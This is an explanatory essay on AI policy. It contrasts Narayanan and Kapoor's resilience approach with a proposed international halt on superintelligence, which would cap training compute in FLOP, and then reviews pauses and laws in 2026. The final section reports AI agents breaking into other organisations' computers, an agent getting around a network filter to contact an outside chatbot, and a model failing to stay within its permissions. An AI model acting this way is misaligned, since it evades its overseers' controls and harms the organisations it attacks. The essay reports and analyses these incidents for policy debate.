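Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. A common method multiplies the harm of an outcome by its probability, so that a 10 per cent risk counts for a tenth of the harm. They think this is useless when nobody can justify the 10 per cent. They also object on principle, because a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, like an impact from the asteroid YR4, and want governments to fund research to reduce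 the uncertainty.

Astronomers could watch the asteroid YR4 without making it more likely to hit the Earth, and they had seven years before it arrived. With AI, making the decisive observation might require building the dangerous system. But some of the uncertainty can be reduced more safely. For example, the records of OpenAI's agents are evidence about whether current systems seek resources that nobody gave them.

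The AI Futures Project's counterexample is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, as discussed by the economist Tyler Cowen. On 3 March 2020 Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new virus. People he called growthers saw how fast it had spread in Wuhan and extrapolated to a pandemic. Base-raters replied that this forecast relied on unproven assumptions, such as equally fast spread in other countries, and that the world seldom changes so quickly. Cowen acknowledged that thinking like a base-rater often works better than trusting experts. He did not choose a side, though he was growing more worried. Eight days later the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. The AI Futures Project concludes that people should have acted in time on their best guess instead of waiting for proof.

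The example shows that an unproven danger can be real, but whoever chose it knew how it ended. The AI Futures Project itself mentions that people panicked over Halley's Comet in 1910 and nothing happened. The growthers also had case numbers to extrapolate from, whereas nobody has a series of small irreversible AI catastrophes from which to project a larger one. In both cases, the burden of a precaution matters as much as the evidence for the danger. In February 2020, very little evidence was needed to justify ordering more masks, but closing every school required much more. AI policy proposals vary in the same way, from paying hospitals to improve their computer security to halting AI research worldwide.

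### Resilience against nonproliferation

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) agrees that much of what people fear from AI is normal for a new technology. Railways also created financial bubbles, and coal mines went through a dangerous period before regulators caught up. But AI might begin to improve itself, whereas cars, he writes, "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He concludes that AI is abnormal and needs extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

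Narayanan and Kapoor begin their reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, with three signs that a government measure is extraordinary: it acts against harm that has not yet occurred, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these signs a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

They mainly criticize *nonproliferation*, the policy of limiting who can build or obtain a dangerous capability. It worked to some extent for nuclear weapons, at enormous expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to get. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. To stop the spread, a government would have to license models, forbid companies to release weights and perhaps control where researchers may work.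 Such powers can also damage useful technology. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer under its arms-export law for releasing some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that nonproliferation also concentrates risk. If everyone depends on a few approved models, a weakness in one model exposes everyone who uses it, much as malicious programs in the 2000s spread through computers that ran Microsoft Windows. And if a cheaper training method lets others catch up, a country that relied on keeping models scarce will have no other defence ready.

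Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen whatever an attacker might target than restrict AI. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, and these checks work equally well whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library. Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject every restriction, though. They consider limits on chip exports modest, and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

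They admit that the United States is bad at the sort of policymaking resilience requires, in which Congress, federal agencies, hospitals and power companies must all do their part. They also write that some measures that spread AI widely, such as encouraging open models and competition, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Compromise on those measures will therefore not satisfy both sides.

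### The case for an international halt

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues, who also work at MIRI, think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building a superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

The treaty would limit the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

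- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP.** Nobody may carry out the training.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.** Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- **Below 10²² FLOP.** Anyone may train a model freely.

The treaty's limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times the permitted amount of calculation. To enforce the limit, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would take about two years to reach the ban's limit but only a week to reach the lower limit for monitoring. Small groups could therefore secretly break the monitoring rule far more easily than the ban.

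Better methods also produce more capable AI with the same amount of computation, so a limit on computation alone would weaken over time. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research, and inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up benefits of AI, end America's lead, risk exposing secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist.

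Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they conclude that the halt must cover every country. Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions would gain only months, but they conclude that governments should use that time to build defences. A global halt would require even more cooperation between institutions than resilience does, and rival powers would have to cooperate too. But resilience also has a gap. Screening DNA orders defends against people who use AI, and nobody has shown what would withstand a system much more capable than its overseers.

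### Measures that both sides accept

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Thompson names three measures on which people who call AI normal and people who call it abnormal agree. Developers should disclose more about their systems, auditors should examine them, and the law should protect outside researchers who test them for safety. Their 2025 essay adds others that they hope everyone can support, whatever the future of AI:

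- early-warning systems
- compulsory reports of harmful incidents
- protection for whistleblowers
- more technical experts in government
- money for research on risks

Scher and colleagues' treaty would also need several of these measures, especially whistleblowers and expert inspectors. People who want a halt consider such measures far too little, and written agreement has not led to many laws. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their reply in May 2026, they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on the undisputed points.

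### Pauses and laws in 2026

That summer, two leading developers interrupted their work after their models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic stopped external tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

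OpenAI announced its pause about a month after it had linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which was far faster than the limits on lead. But the pause did not fix the problem. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume training only once it was confident it had further safeguards.

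OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company acted before the public was harmed, at some cost to itself, and defenders of the normal-technology view can fairly cite this as the system working. Those who hold the exception view can point to the repeated escapes. They can add that all of the escapes were survivable, so they tested correction only in cases where it was possible. OpenAI also decides whether to resume, and it has competitors and investors to consider.

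On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Both sides of the dispute support these measures, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Illinois has gone further with a law that requires audits.

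The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also demand information, evaluate a model and order its maker to withdraw it. But a week before these powers took effect, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European law also deals mainly with models that companies put on the market, while most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never released.
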